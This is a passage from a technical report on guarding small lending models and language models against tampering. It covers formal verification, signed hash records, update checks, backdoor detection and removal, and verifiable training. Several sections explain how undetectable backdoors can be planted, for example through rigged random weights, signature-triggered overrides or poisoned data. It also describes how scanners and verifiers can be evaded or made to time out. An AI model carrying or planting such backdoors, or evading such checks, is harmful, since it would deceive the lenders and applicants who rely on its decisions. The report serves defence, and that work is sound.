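The verifier has already done the hard part, which is finding the cases and the multipliers. The checking program only has to confirm that the cases cover everything, then multiply and add. It can use exact fractions, and it may be short enough for a person to review line by line. A bug in the verifier could then stop it from finding a proof, but couldn't make the checker accept a false one. The check would still apply to the model computed without rounding, so the lender would need to deal with rounding separately.

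In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) count a technique as formal only if it produces something that a second, independent tool could check. Most verifiers in the competition would not meet this standard when they report that a property is proved, because they don't have to supply the proof. Ladner and colleagues cite several projects that generate checkable proofs, and they describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. For a decision as important as a mortgage, a lender should prefer a slower tool that writes out its proof, if one can handle the model.

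### Tying the proof to the approved model

A proof applies only to the file that the verifier read. If the lender verifies a clean copy and runs a tampered one, the proof is correct and useless. The lender should therefore sign a record containing

(model root, hash of the specification, verifier and version, result, hash of the proof)

and enter it in the same log as the manifest. As long as the model on the server matches the model root, the proof still applies and nobody needs to repeat it. The specification needs its own hash because someone could otherwise replace the forbidden region with a smaller one that the tampered model obeys.

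Verifiers generally read models in a standard format called ONNX, so many lenders will have to convert their weight files first. The conversion can also make the two copies diverge. The simplest solution is to approve the ONNX file, include it in the manifest and run that file on the server. Otherwise the lender has to check the conversion, as it would for a quantised copy.

The rule should also be stated in terms of the figures on the application form. The forbidden region is then everyone with an income of at most 80,000 and a debt of at least 35,000. If a tamperer makes the preprocessing code divide debts by 100,000 instead of 50,000, a rule about the scaled figures still holds because the network hasn't changed, but a rule about the original figures fails, since an applicant with an income of 80,000 and a debt of 35,000 now reaches the network as (0.8, 0.35) and gets a loan. Division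 by a constant is easy to add to the network as an extra layer. Several designers of competition problems similarly added the surrounding calculations to the network so that the verifier would cover them.

When a hash no longer matches, the verifier can help the lender judge how urgent the problem is. Checking the altered file against the rules may produce a counterexample that shows which applicants are at risk and which past decisions to review. If all the rules still hold, the change didn't cause the outcomes the lender fears most, but the lender should still replace the file and find out who changed it.

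### Proving a rule about a secret model

A regulator may want proof that a model obeys a rule when the lender won't reveal the model's weights. The written proof above would reveal them, because its multipliers are derived from the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can hide both the weights and the written proof. The lender commits to the weights, then proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and a list of cases and multipliers that the checking program accepts.

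This should be feasible for small models, because checking the list takes only additions, multiplications and comparisons, which proof systems already handle. The amount of computation depends on both the number of cases and the size of the model. With 1,611 cases, the average for ACAS Xu, the lender would have to prove many more steps than for a single decision. For comparison, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, a system that proves a single run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, with a proof of about 101 kB. If the regulator trusts the hardware, the lender could instead run the verifier inside a TEE and publish a signed result, which would take much less computation.

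The lender could also prove a weaker claim, that the model approves men and women on a fixed list of applicants at similar rates. It would prove in zero knowledge what the committed model decides for each applicant on the list, then prove that the approval rates are similar. The proofs for each applicant are the same as for ordinary decisions, so the computation required grows with the length of the list. But the result doesn't cover applicants who aren't on the list. The regulator should also choose the list, and only after the lender has committed to the weights. Otherwise the lender could pick applicants who make the model look fair, or train the model to treat those applicants well.

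## Re-checking a model after an authorised update

Lenders retrain their models on recent loans, prune them (remove weights or units that contribute little), or quantise them to run on cheaper machines. These updates all change the hash, as tampering does. Suppose an engineer retrains the loan model with permission, and somebody slips the change from −3 to −1 into the new file before anyone signs it. The lender expects a new hash, so the mismatch raises no suspicion.

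The safest response to an authorised update is to repeat the whole review before approving the new version, but the lender may have to do this every week. The lender could instead prove that the new version still obeys the old specifications. This is less work, but it misses changes that don't violate those specifications, such as weakening the debt penalty from −3 to −2.5.

The lender could also try to prove that the new version is equivalent to the approved model, meaning that both make the same decisions on every input in a stated set. If the proof succeeds, the new version keeps everything the reviewers accepted in the old model's decisions on those inputs, including behaviour that nobody wrote down as a rule, but it also keeps the old model's faults. This approach suits pruning and quantisation, which should not change decisions. Retraining is usually meant to change some decisions,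 so the lender needs to find out which ones.

### Bounding the difference directly

The obvious way to compare two models is to bound each score separately and subtract, but this gives far too wide a range because the calculation doesn't use the fact that both scores belong to the same applicant. Over the whole square of applicants, interval bounds put the approved model's score between −2 and 1.8, and the altered model's between −0.8 and 1.8. Subtracting the first range from the second gives a difference between −2.6 and 3.8.

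Differential verification, which Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the difference itself through both networks. For each connection,

difference passed on = new weight × difference so far + change in weight × old value

The verifier adds these up for each unit, along with any change in the unit's constant. In the loan example, both versions compute the same h1 and h2, so there is no difference until the last step. There the weight on h2 has risen by 2, which gives

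new score − old score = 2·ReLU(debt − 0.4)

The two versions therefore agree wherever debt is at most 0.4, and their scores never differ by more than 1.2. The update never lowers a score, so nobody loses a loan. A reviewer only needs to check applicants with debts above 0.4 whom the approved model refused with a score of −1.2 or higher. If the engineer had said that the update only quantised the weights to 8 bits, the reviewer would know that something was wrong, because quantisation would move each weight by little more than 0.01, which can't explain a gap of 1.2.

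In a real network the early layers usually change too, so the difference passes through ReLUs. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) track this difference with a separate zonotope. Their tool, VeryDiff, distinguishes nine cases for each unit, depending on whether its input is always positive, always negative or uncertain in each version. The difference passes through unchanged if both inputs are always positive and becomes zero if both are always negative. Only three of the nine cases require a new approximation of the difference.

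Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on a four-core desktop computer, with a limit of two minutes per question. They asked whether the outputs of pruned versions of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks stayed within 0.05 of the originals. VeryDiff settled 303 of 306 questions, with 150 proofs and 153 counterexamples. The 2024 version of α,β-CROWN settled 271, and VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast on questions that both could answer. On pruned digit classifiers, VeryDiff found twice as many proofs but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, so it makes sense to run both.

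### Requiring agreement only on confident decisions

Nearly equal scores don't guarantee equal decisions. If the cutoff for a loan is zero, an applicant who scored −0.005 before the update gets a loan if the update raises her score by 0.01. Pruning almost always moves the decision boundary a little, so the original and pruned models usually disagree on at least one applicant in a large set.

Even where the old and new models make the same decision for every applicant in the set, proving it can be very hard. Teuber and colleagues show that the problem is co-NP-complete, like the monotonicity and fairness problems in the previous section. In their tests, tracking the difference between the two models made these proofs slower, and slightly fewer of them succeeded. Whenever the decision boundary runs through the set, the set contains applicants whose old score is exactly 0, and even a tiny difference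 might flip their decisions.

Teuber and colleagues therefore require the two versions to agree only where the old one was confident. Many classifiers use a formula called softmax to turn their scores into confidences that add up to 100%. If the old model's confidence in its answer is at least δ, the winning score must lead every other score by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For a confidence of 90%, the lead is about 2.2. VeryDiff then tries to prove that the update never overturns a lead of that size. The proof relies on the old model's confidence, which seems reasonable because the lender has already approved that model.

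The lender must choose the threshold carefully. Suppose it treats the loan score as the lead of "approve" over "refuse". The tampering moves the score by at most 1.2, so the two versions agree wherever the approved model is at least 77% confident. But the approved model refused the applicant at (0.8, 0.8) with a score of −0.6, which is only 65% confidence, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. At a threshold of 90%, every possible update would pass, because all loan scores lie between −2 and 2 and no decision reaches 90% confidence. Before relying on such a proof, the lender should count how many of its past decisions reach the threshold.

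The networks that Teuber and colleagues tested this way were small, with 40 to 160 units. One set classified particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Of 1,600 questions about pruned and retrained versions, 1,427 had counterexamples, in which the update had changed a confident decision, partly because pruning had cut some networks' accuracy from about 75% to below 40%. VeryDiff proved 77 of the remaining 173 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18.

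Another set of models, closer to a simple credit model, distinguished two varieties of rice using seven measurements. VeryDiff found proofs for 347 of 1,152 questions about pruned and retrained versions. A lender with a model of this size has a fair chance of getting a proof after a light update, but can't rely on getting one.

The advantage of tracking the difference shrank as the weights changed more, and it was smaller in networks with four hidden layers than in those with two. Teuber and colleagues note that no available equivalence tool properly accounts for floating-point rounding, and therefore excluded one set of quantised networks. A lender that quantises its model should therefore allow a margin for rounding in these proofs as well.

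### Reusing the old proof

When an update is meant to change decisions, the lender can prove the old rules again for the new model, and reusing the old proof may save time. The proof that nobody with an income of at most 0.8 and a debt of at least 0.7 gets a loan had two cases, one with h1 positive and one with h1 zero. Suppose authorised retraining moves the debt weight from −3 to −2.9. The same two cases now give maximum scores of −0.17 and −1.07, so the rule still holds and the verifier doesn't have to search for new cases. If the weight moves to −1 instead, the maximum score in the first case rises to +0.4, which leads directly to the counterexample at (0.8, 0.7).

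*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that automatically reuses the tree of cases branch and bound produced for the original network when checking the updated one. In the paper's worked example, the tree has nine cases, five of them final. A verifier starting from scratch has to calculate bounds for all nine, since it fails on the four larger cases before splitting them. IVAN can go directly to the final five, or to only three after it drops splits that barely improved the bounds last time. It recalculates every bound on the new network, so an unsuitable tree wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

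On networks of up to 9,508 units, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting over for quantised image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for quantised ACAS Xu networks. The table shows the range across five image classifiers; a figure below 1 means that reusing the proof was slower.

| Change to the weights | Speed compared with starting over |
|---|---|
| Quantised to 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 times |
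| Quantised to 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| Random changes of 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| Random changes of 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 times |
| Random changes of 10% | 0.6 to 1.1 times |

IVAN therefore works best for light quantisation, and heavy retraining could easily cancel the gain. It also requires the architecture to stay the same, because the tree refers to individual units.

If an update affects only the last layer, Ugare and colleagues can calculate in advance how large a change is safe. For the loan model, their condition is

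size of the change < margin / largest size of (h1, h2)

where size means the square root of the sum of the squares. In the forbidden region the margin is 0.2 and the size of (h1, h2) is at most 0.75. Any change to the two output weights with a size below 0.26 therefore keeps the rule intact. The condition is cautious, since the debt weight alone can move by about 0.67 before the rule fails.

Pruning can remove units that an old proof refers to. In *MUC-G4*, Li and Li (2025) deal with this by breaking the proof into smaller pieces. For each case in which the rule can't fail, they keep the smallest combination of conditions that rules out a violation, such as "h1 is zero". Their tool treats a removed connection as a weight of zero, checks whether each combination still rules out a violation in the new version, and searches again only where it doesn't.

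For quantised ACAS Xu networks, at least 95% of the combinations still worked in 94% of cases, and verification was on average 14.1 times as fast as starting over. Pruning was harder to handle. When Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from small digit classifiers, at least 80% of the combinations still worked in only 47% of cases, and at most 20% still worked in 17% of cases. Verification was still 9.2 times as fast on average, but in three cases it was much slower than starting over.

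Pruning probably damages old proofs more than quantisation does, although Li and Li tested the two on different kinds of network. Their speed-ups look better than IVAN's partly because they compared their tool with their own plain solver, which was slower than a modern verifier.

### What the 2026 tools can handle

More recent work has clarified when reuse pays off. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates, which are ranges of values at a middle layer from which the rest of the proof is known to succeed. If a new question produces values inside those ranges, the verifier can stop there. With L layers, a template after layer k and a share ρ of questions that fit it, the saving is

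ρ × (L − k) / L

In a network with seven layers, a template after the second layer saves 43% of the time if 60% of the questions fit it, but only 7% if 10% do. Making and checking the templates can easily take longer than the time they save. Das and colleagues' method, which skips templates when they are unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as earlier template reuse. Their study of these limits used networks with 1,400 units.

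Like Das and colleagues, several other groups asked many questions about one unchanged network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times from a method that, much like Li and Li's, stores combinations that can't occur. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two runs of the same network on similar inputs. They split cases by the sign of the difference between matching units, which might also help when comparing an old version of a network with a new one.

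Two other projects address compressed models but give weaker guarantees. *SimCert* (2026) certifies similar behaviour only with a stated probability, and *T3C* (2026) estimates how much the outputs can change on a fixed set of calibration inputs. Both could miss a change that affects a single account.

The most relevant work for larger models, *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), describes a way to verify that implementations of the same model for different software frameworks are equivalent. This could help a lender that moves its model to a new software library, but it doesn't cover changes to the weights.

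These questions have also become easier to ask. The older standard format allowed only one network per verification question, so researchers had to merge two networks into one before comparing them. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) allows several networks in a single question, such as whether a model still behaves the same near a given input after retraining or quantisation. According to Ladner and colleagues, every problem set in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in the new format, and the tools could handle most of them.

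### A procedure for updates

A lender could handle each update as follows.

1. Before making the change, the engineer records its purpose, which entries in the manifest it will alter and which decisions it should affect.
2. A second person compares the old and new manifests. An update to the weights shouldn't alter the threshold file, for example. If the engineer says that only the last layer changed, the Merkle tree will show whether other parts of the weight file did too.
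3. If the change follows a fixed recipe, as quantisation does, the second person repeats it from the approved model and checks that the result is identical. A match rules out tampering during that step, provided that the recipe and the software are sound.
4. For a small model, she runs the verifier on the old rules and bounds the difference from the last version that had a full review.
5. She examines the decisions that changed. If she accepts them, she signs the new manifest and a record containing the old and new model roots, the reason for the change and the results of the checks.
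6. The lender makes new probes, updates the expected values for attestation and stops its servers from accepting the old version.

In the fourth step, comparing the new version only with its immediate predecessor could miss gradual tampering. A tamperer could raise the debt weight from −3 to −1 by adding 0.1 in each of 20 updates, none of which would move any score by more than 0.06.

If the verifier runs out of time, the lender should treat the rule as unproved, even if the old version passed easily. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing its behaviour. It is meant to create difficult test problems, but a tamperer could use it in the hope that the lender will waive a check that never finishes.

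### Models too large for a proof

With a large language model, tests have to replace the proofs in the fourth step. The lender should run both versions on the same cases and list every decision that changed, because comparing average accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen past applications gets a different decision, the lender can be 95% confident that the update affects fewer than 0.03% of similar applications. For a bank with a million accounts, up to about 300 decisions could still change. The lender should therefore add cases from small groups where a wrong decision would be costly, such as applicants with very large debts.

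Boundary probes for the old version are useful here too, but many will flip after an honest update, so a flip alone isn't evidence of tampering. The pattern of flips can be more revealing, because rounding errors would normally turn some refusals into approvals and vice versa. If every flip is an approval for somebody with heavy debts, the engineer should have to explain why.

These tests will probably miss a change that favours a single account, or a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the test cases. The signed records can't reveal such a change either, but they help once somebody discovers it. If the lender has kept every version of the model and the fault remained in every later version, investigators can find the update that introduced it with a binary search, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 versions. The record for that update shows who made the change and who approved it.

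## Tampering that happened before approval: backdoors and records of training

Searching old versions for the update that introduced a fault works only if some earlier version didn't have the fault. Suppose a contractor relabelled heavily indebted defaulters as good payers, trained the lender's first model on the altered records, and delivered it with a debt weight of −1. The lender reviewed and approved it.

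Every identity check then passes, because each one compares the running system with the approved model, and the two are the same. Even the decisions on the boundary probes never flip, because the lender made the probes from that model.

A weight of −1 changes the decision for a whole group of applicants, so a reviewer who tries a few test cases with heavy debt could notice it. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it has no visible effect until the input contains its trigger.

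### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few details of any refused application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

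In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains on the data and returns a classifier and a key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a nearby input to which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

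The two main theorems differ in what the tester can see. One covers every kind of model, but it shows that the backdoor is undetectable only to a tester who is limited to sending inputs and reading the answers. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures require the same assumption. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the model and treats part of each application as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Finding a trigger without the key would require forging a signature, which is infeasible even for a bank that has the model's code, although that bank might notice the signature check in the code.

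The other theorem covers a tester who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses a network with one hidden layer. The method draws that layer's weights at random and never adjusts them, so training sets only the output weights w. The decision is the sign of

w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂·cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

where each g is a list of random weights, b is a random constant, and g·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. A dishonest trainer draws the g's from a rigged distribution. They look random, but there is a secret vector s for which every g·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application shifts each cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign. The whole sum then changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval.

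The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Anyone who could efficiently tell the rigged weights from honestly trained ones could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible and already base encryption on. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

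For these networks, the theorem rules out every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet, unless the cryptographic assumption is false. It differs from Wurm's proof that detecting triggers is hard in the worst case, because it concerns backdoors built on purpose. But it doesn't show that all backdoors are undetectable, and many that attackers plant by poisoning data leave traces. It also doesn't cover deep networks whose layers all change during training, such as language models. Whether somebody could hide a backdoor equally well in those is an open question.

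The attack also needs enough possible inputs to hide a key. The two-unit loan model has only about 5 billion possible applicants, so a lender can run the model on all of them and list everyone who gets a loan, and no key could stay hidden. A model that also reads names, addresses and free text has far too many possible inputs to check this way.

Retraining a bought model may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers as before but gradient descent never changes any of its weights. The rewritten network has one extra layer and is similar in size to the original.

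### Would a robustness proof still exclude the trigger?

A formal proof can rule out backdoor triggers inside the region it covers. If a sound verifier proves that the model refuses everyone within 0.04 of the applicant at (0.8, 0.8), the proof also covers any application that a key holder could construct there. A trigger that got an application in that region approved would be a counterexample, so the proof couldn't have succeeded. This holds even if nobody suspects a backdoor.

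Such a proof is hard to get. Suppose an honest training method always produced robust models and an efficient verifier could always prove that they were robust. The verifier would fail on the backdoored version, because every input has a trigger nearby, and this failure would reveal the backdoor. But the theorem rules out any efficient test for the backdoor. So for models of this kind, an efficient verifier must also fail on honest versions, and a lender whose verifier runs out of time learns nothing about whether there is a backdoor.

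Formal proofs are much more practical for small decision models, because verifiers often finish checking them. The lender should choose a region of inputs that covers the triggers an attacker might use. A robustness proof around one applicant doesn't cover a trigger that changes her application by more than the stated distance, but a proof that the model refuses everyone with an income of at most 80,000 and a debt of at least 35,000 covers every combination of final digits in those amounts. If the model also reads the applicant's address, the proof has to hold for every possible address. It must also account for rounding on the actual machine, because a trigger could exploit a difference between the machine's arithmetic and the arithmetic in the proof.

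### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse one method, which adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. It works if the noise is much larger than the trigger, the change to the input that activates the backdoor. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

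Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out a more basic weakness. An attacker who wants to favour one applicant can corrupt the model's answers for every input close to hers, so all the noisy copies give the same wrong answer. Their own methods query the model on random inputs, which may be far from hers.

Suppose a lender buys a model that sets interest rates, and the right rate in per cent is 5 + 4·debt − 2·income. The applicant at (0.8, 0.8) should pay 6.6%, but a backdoor makes the model return 2%. The lender ignores that rate and queries the model at two other points on a straight line through hers, such as (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6). The model returns 5.8% and 6.2%, and extending the line gives 6.6%. The lender repeats this with many random lines and takes the median. Since the model is right about most applicants, few of the lines include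 a wrong rate.

Extending a line magnifies small errors. If each of the two answers could be off by 0.1, the result could be off by 0.3. In the basic theorem, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of inputs to the model.

A second method works when the inputs are yes-or-no values and a few simple patterns mostly determine the right answer, as in a shallow decision tree. It uses the suspect model only to identify those patterns, then estimates their strength from clean data.

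Both methods assume that the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a few dominant patterns. The lender has to know this beforehand, although it can check by sampling that the model is accurate on average. The basic linear theorem also requires inputs spread evenly over a region, which real applicants aren't. Even the small loan model isn't linear, because its score bends at a debt of 0.4 and a line extended across the bend gives a wrong score. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

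### How well detection works on language models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of a programme on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. Two approaches to detection came from the programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models when there are clean models for comparison, and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's tests. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

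Later results are more encouraging for simple triggers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that requires the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat the examples that somebody used to plant the backdoor.
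2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the prompt, whether the output becomes less varied, and whether it differs from the usual output.
4. It ranks the fragments as possible triggers.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

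Other methods need different kinds of access to the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs only the model's answers, which it feeds back to the model as new prompts. The table gives their results and the scanner's rates, which are taken from AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

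| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparing fine-tuned weights | All 50 models in one run | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Feeding answers back | 23 triggers in 1,067 rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds |

The false-alarm figures rest on very few clean models. A method that raises no alarms on 13 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. The two false alarms from the weight comparison came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both alarms, but a buyer rarely knows how a downloaded model was trained. On Qwen, one of the three model families tested, the alarm threshold depends on a single clean model. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in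 Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labels clean models "suspicious", which gives a buyer little help in choosing between them.

The detection and false alarm rates for feeding answers back are per round, so the chance of each outcome grows with more rounds. If the rounds were independent, 100 of them would find a trigger in 89% of backdoored models and raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean ones. But the results differed a lot between models. The method found a trigger in 7% of rounds on Qwen-3, and both false alarms came from Llama-3.2.

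False alarms matter because backdoors are presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. Microsoft's scanner produces a suspected trigger that somebody can test, so its alarms are easier to confirm than a high score from a weight comparison.

All these tests also used backdoors that researchers had planted themselves, mostly with a fixed phrase as the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other types of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled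 outputs was related to that trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning when they already knew what the backdoor did, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. Attackers can also adapt to a known detector. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), one weight-based detector found none of the poisoned models.

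A buyer can also watch for triggers while the model is running. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.987 to 0.992 for telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones on Llama 3.1 8B, again with a simple trigger. That is close to perfect, but an AUC doesn't show how many ordinary requests the method would flag, which a bank handling a million requests a day would need to know.

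Methods for removing backdoors have also improved. *BackFlush* (2026) describes one that needs no knowledge of the trigger. It reduced the rate at which triggers worked from 95–99% to less than 1%, with little loss in text quality. Yet Reese and colleagues warn that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. A test with known triggers can't show whether an unknown one survived. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which safety training failed to remove backdoors and one form of that training made them harder to detect.

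### Hardware records of which data produced which weights

A buyer can ask the supplier for evidence of how it made the weights, instead of searching the finished weights. Repeating the training rarely works as a check, because two runs with the same code and data usually give slightly different weights, and a large run costs too much to repeat.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a proof of concept from the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers that stores the results of measured boot. AICert adds the training procedure, the data and the finished weights to this record, and the TPM produces a certificate that ties them together. A buyer who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate. If someone at the supplier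 had secretly added a file of relabelled loans, the hashes wouldn't match.

AICert covers only fine-tuning, so its record doesn't cover backdoors already in the base model. It worked only with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it when Aguirre and Millet described it. They overstate its abilities when they write that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, since they also acknowledge that the project doesn't yet address poisoned models and datasets.

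TEEs with confidential GPUs now offer a stronger version. PAL\*M, the research prototype that can attest to training as well as to answers, adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations, according to Chantasantitam and colleagues. The supplier doesn't have to show its data to the buyer. But like other attestation, it is weaker when the supplier is the suspect and owns the machine.

### Proving the training itself

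Proof-of-learning is an older idea that needs no special hardware. The trainer saves the model at regular intervals, and a checker picks some intervals, repeats the training between the saved copies, and compares the results. Xia and colleagues class it as low-overhead but note that its guarantee is only statistical. Rounding can cause small differences that the checker has to tolerate, and a dishonest trainer can try to hide changes within that tolerance. Checking only some intervals can also miss brief tampering.

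A zero-knowledge proof can cover every training step without revealing the data or weights. But training is much harder to prove than a single answer, because the proof has to include the calculation that adjusts the weights. Early systems handled only simple models such as logistic regression. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

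Fine-tuning a small add-on while the rest of the model stays fixed is easier to prove. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would need roughly 34 to 69 hours of proving on one GPU. This might be acceptable for a bank's most important model, but the proof does not cover the training of the fixed part.

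Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by proving how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test data, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on it. For the operations their prototype covers, this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The trainer can't tailor the model to a test it hasn't seen. But a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's data happened to contain the trigger, so this method can't replace a record of training.

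ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, is more useful for investigating poisoned data. The trainer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later ask questions about the committed data, such as how many heavily indebted borrowers it lists as having repaid, and get answers with proof that they are correct.

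For the largest models there is only a design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose the following.

1. Before training, the trainer publishes commitments to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and a device on the network independently records what the machines send each other.
3. An auditor picks a step and some of the values in it at random.
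4. The trainer repeats that step and proves in zero knowledge that the committed procedure gives the recorded values.

They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that comes from making the GPUs give identical results. An auditor who sampled 4,605 values would almost certainly notice if 1% of all the values were wrong, but would have less than a 0.5% chance of noticing if only one in a million were wrong.

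Nobody has built the complete system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the weight-adjusting calculation for a network with at least a million parameters, which they say has never been done. They presumably mean in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, since they also cite proofs for larger networks converted to integers. The design doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or reinforcement learning after the main training. Both are common in the most capable models, so the cost estimate doesn't apply to them.

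### What a perfect record of training still misses

Suppose all of this worked and the contractor trained the loan model under a complete proof, but he relabelled the defaulters before committing to the data. The proof would correctly show that untampered code turned this data into a weight of −1. A record of training can reveal a change made after the commitment, but not whether the data was accurate to begin with.

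The problem is worse for language models because their developers collect much of the training text from the public internet, where an attacker can plant documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow. Poisoned examples therefore make up a smaller share of a larger dataset, and someone reading a sample is less likely to find one. Models can also have hidden weaknesses that no attacker planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn false shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these like a planted trigger.

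A trainer can also plant a backdoor by rigging the random numbers used in training. The backdoor in random Fourier features needs nothing else, so a proof that the trainer ran the right code on the right data would not detect it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them properly, or that several parties generate them together. In the design for the largest models, the trainer commits to its own starting weights, so an auditor should ask where those weights came from.

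A training record is still useful because, if somebody discovers in two years that a batch of loan files was false, it shows which models were trained on that batch. The supplier should therefore keep the data as well as its hash.

### What a buyer can do

A lender buying a small decision model should consider training its own instead. It already has the loan records, and training the model itself rules out tampering by an outside trainer, although it would still need to check its own staff and data. If it buys a model, it should insist on getting the weights and prove that the model follows the lender's most important rules for every possible applicant. Trying to prove that nobody with a debt above 0.75 gets a loan would expose the contractor's −1, however he produced it.

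The lender can also remove small variations in the input that a trigger might rely on. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax model with a backdoor that responds to whether someone writes "East 64th Street" or "E 64th St." Converting every address to one standard form before the model sees it would disable that trigger, and rounding loan amounts to the nearest hundred would disable a trigger in the last two digits. The lender should approve the model with these steps in place and list them in the manifest.

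Proofs about every input are infeasible for a language model. The buyer should ask the supplier for a signed record of training and fine-tuning, scan the weights if they are available, and treat a clean scan as weak evidence. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data selection, checks on the model's origin, run-time filtering and continuous monitoring, and having a dedicated team attack the model before it goes into use.

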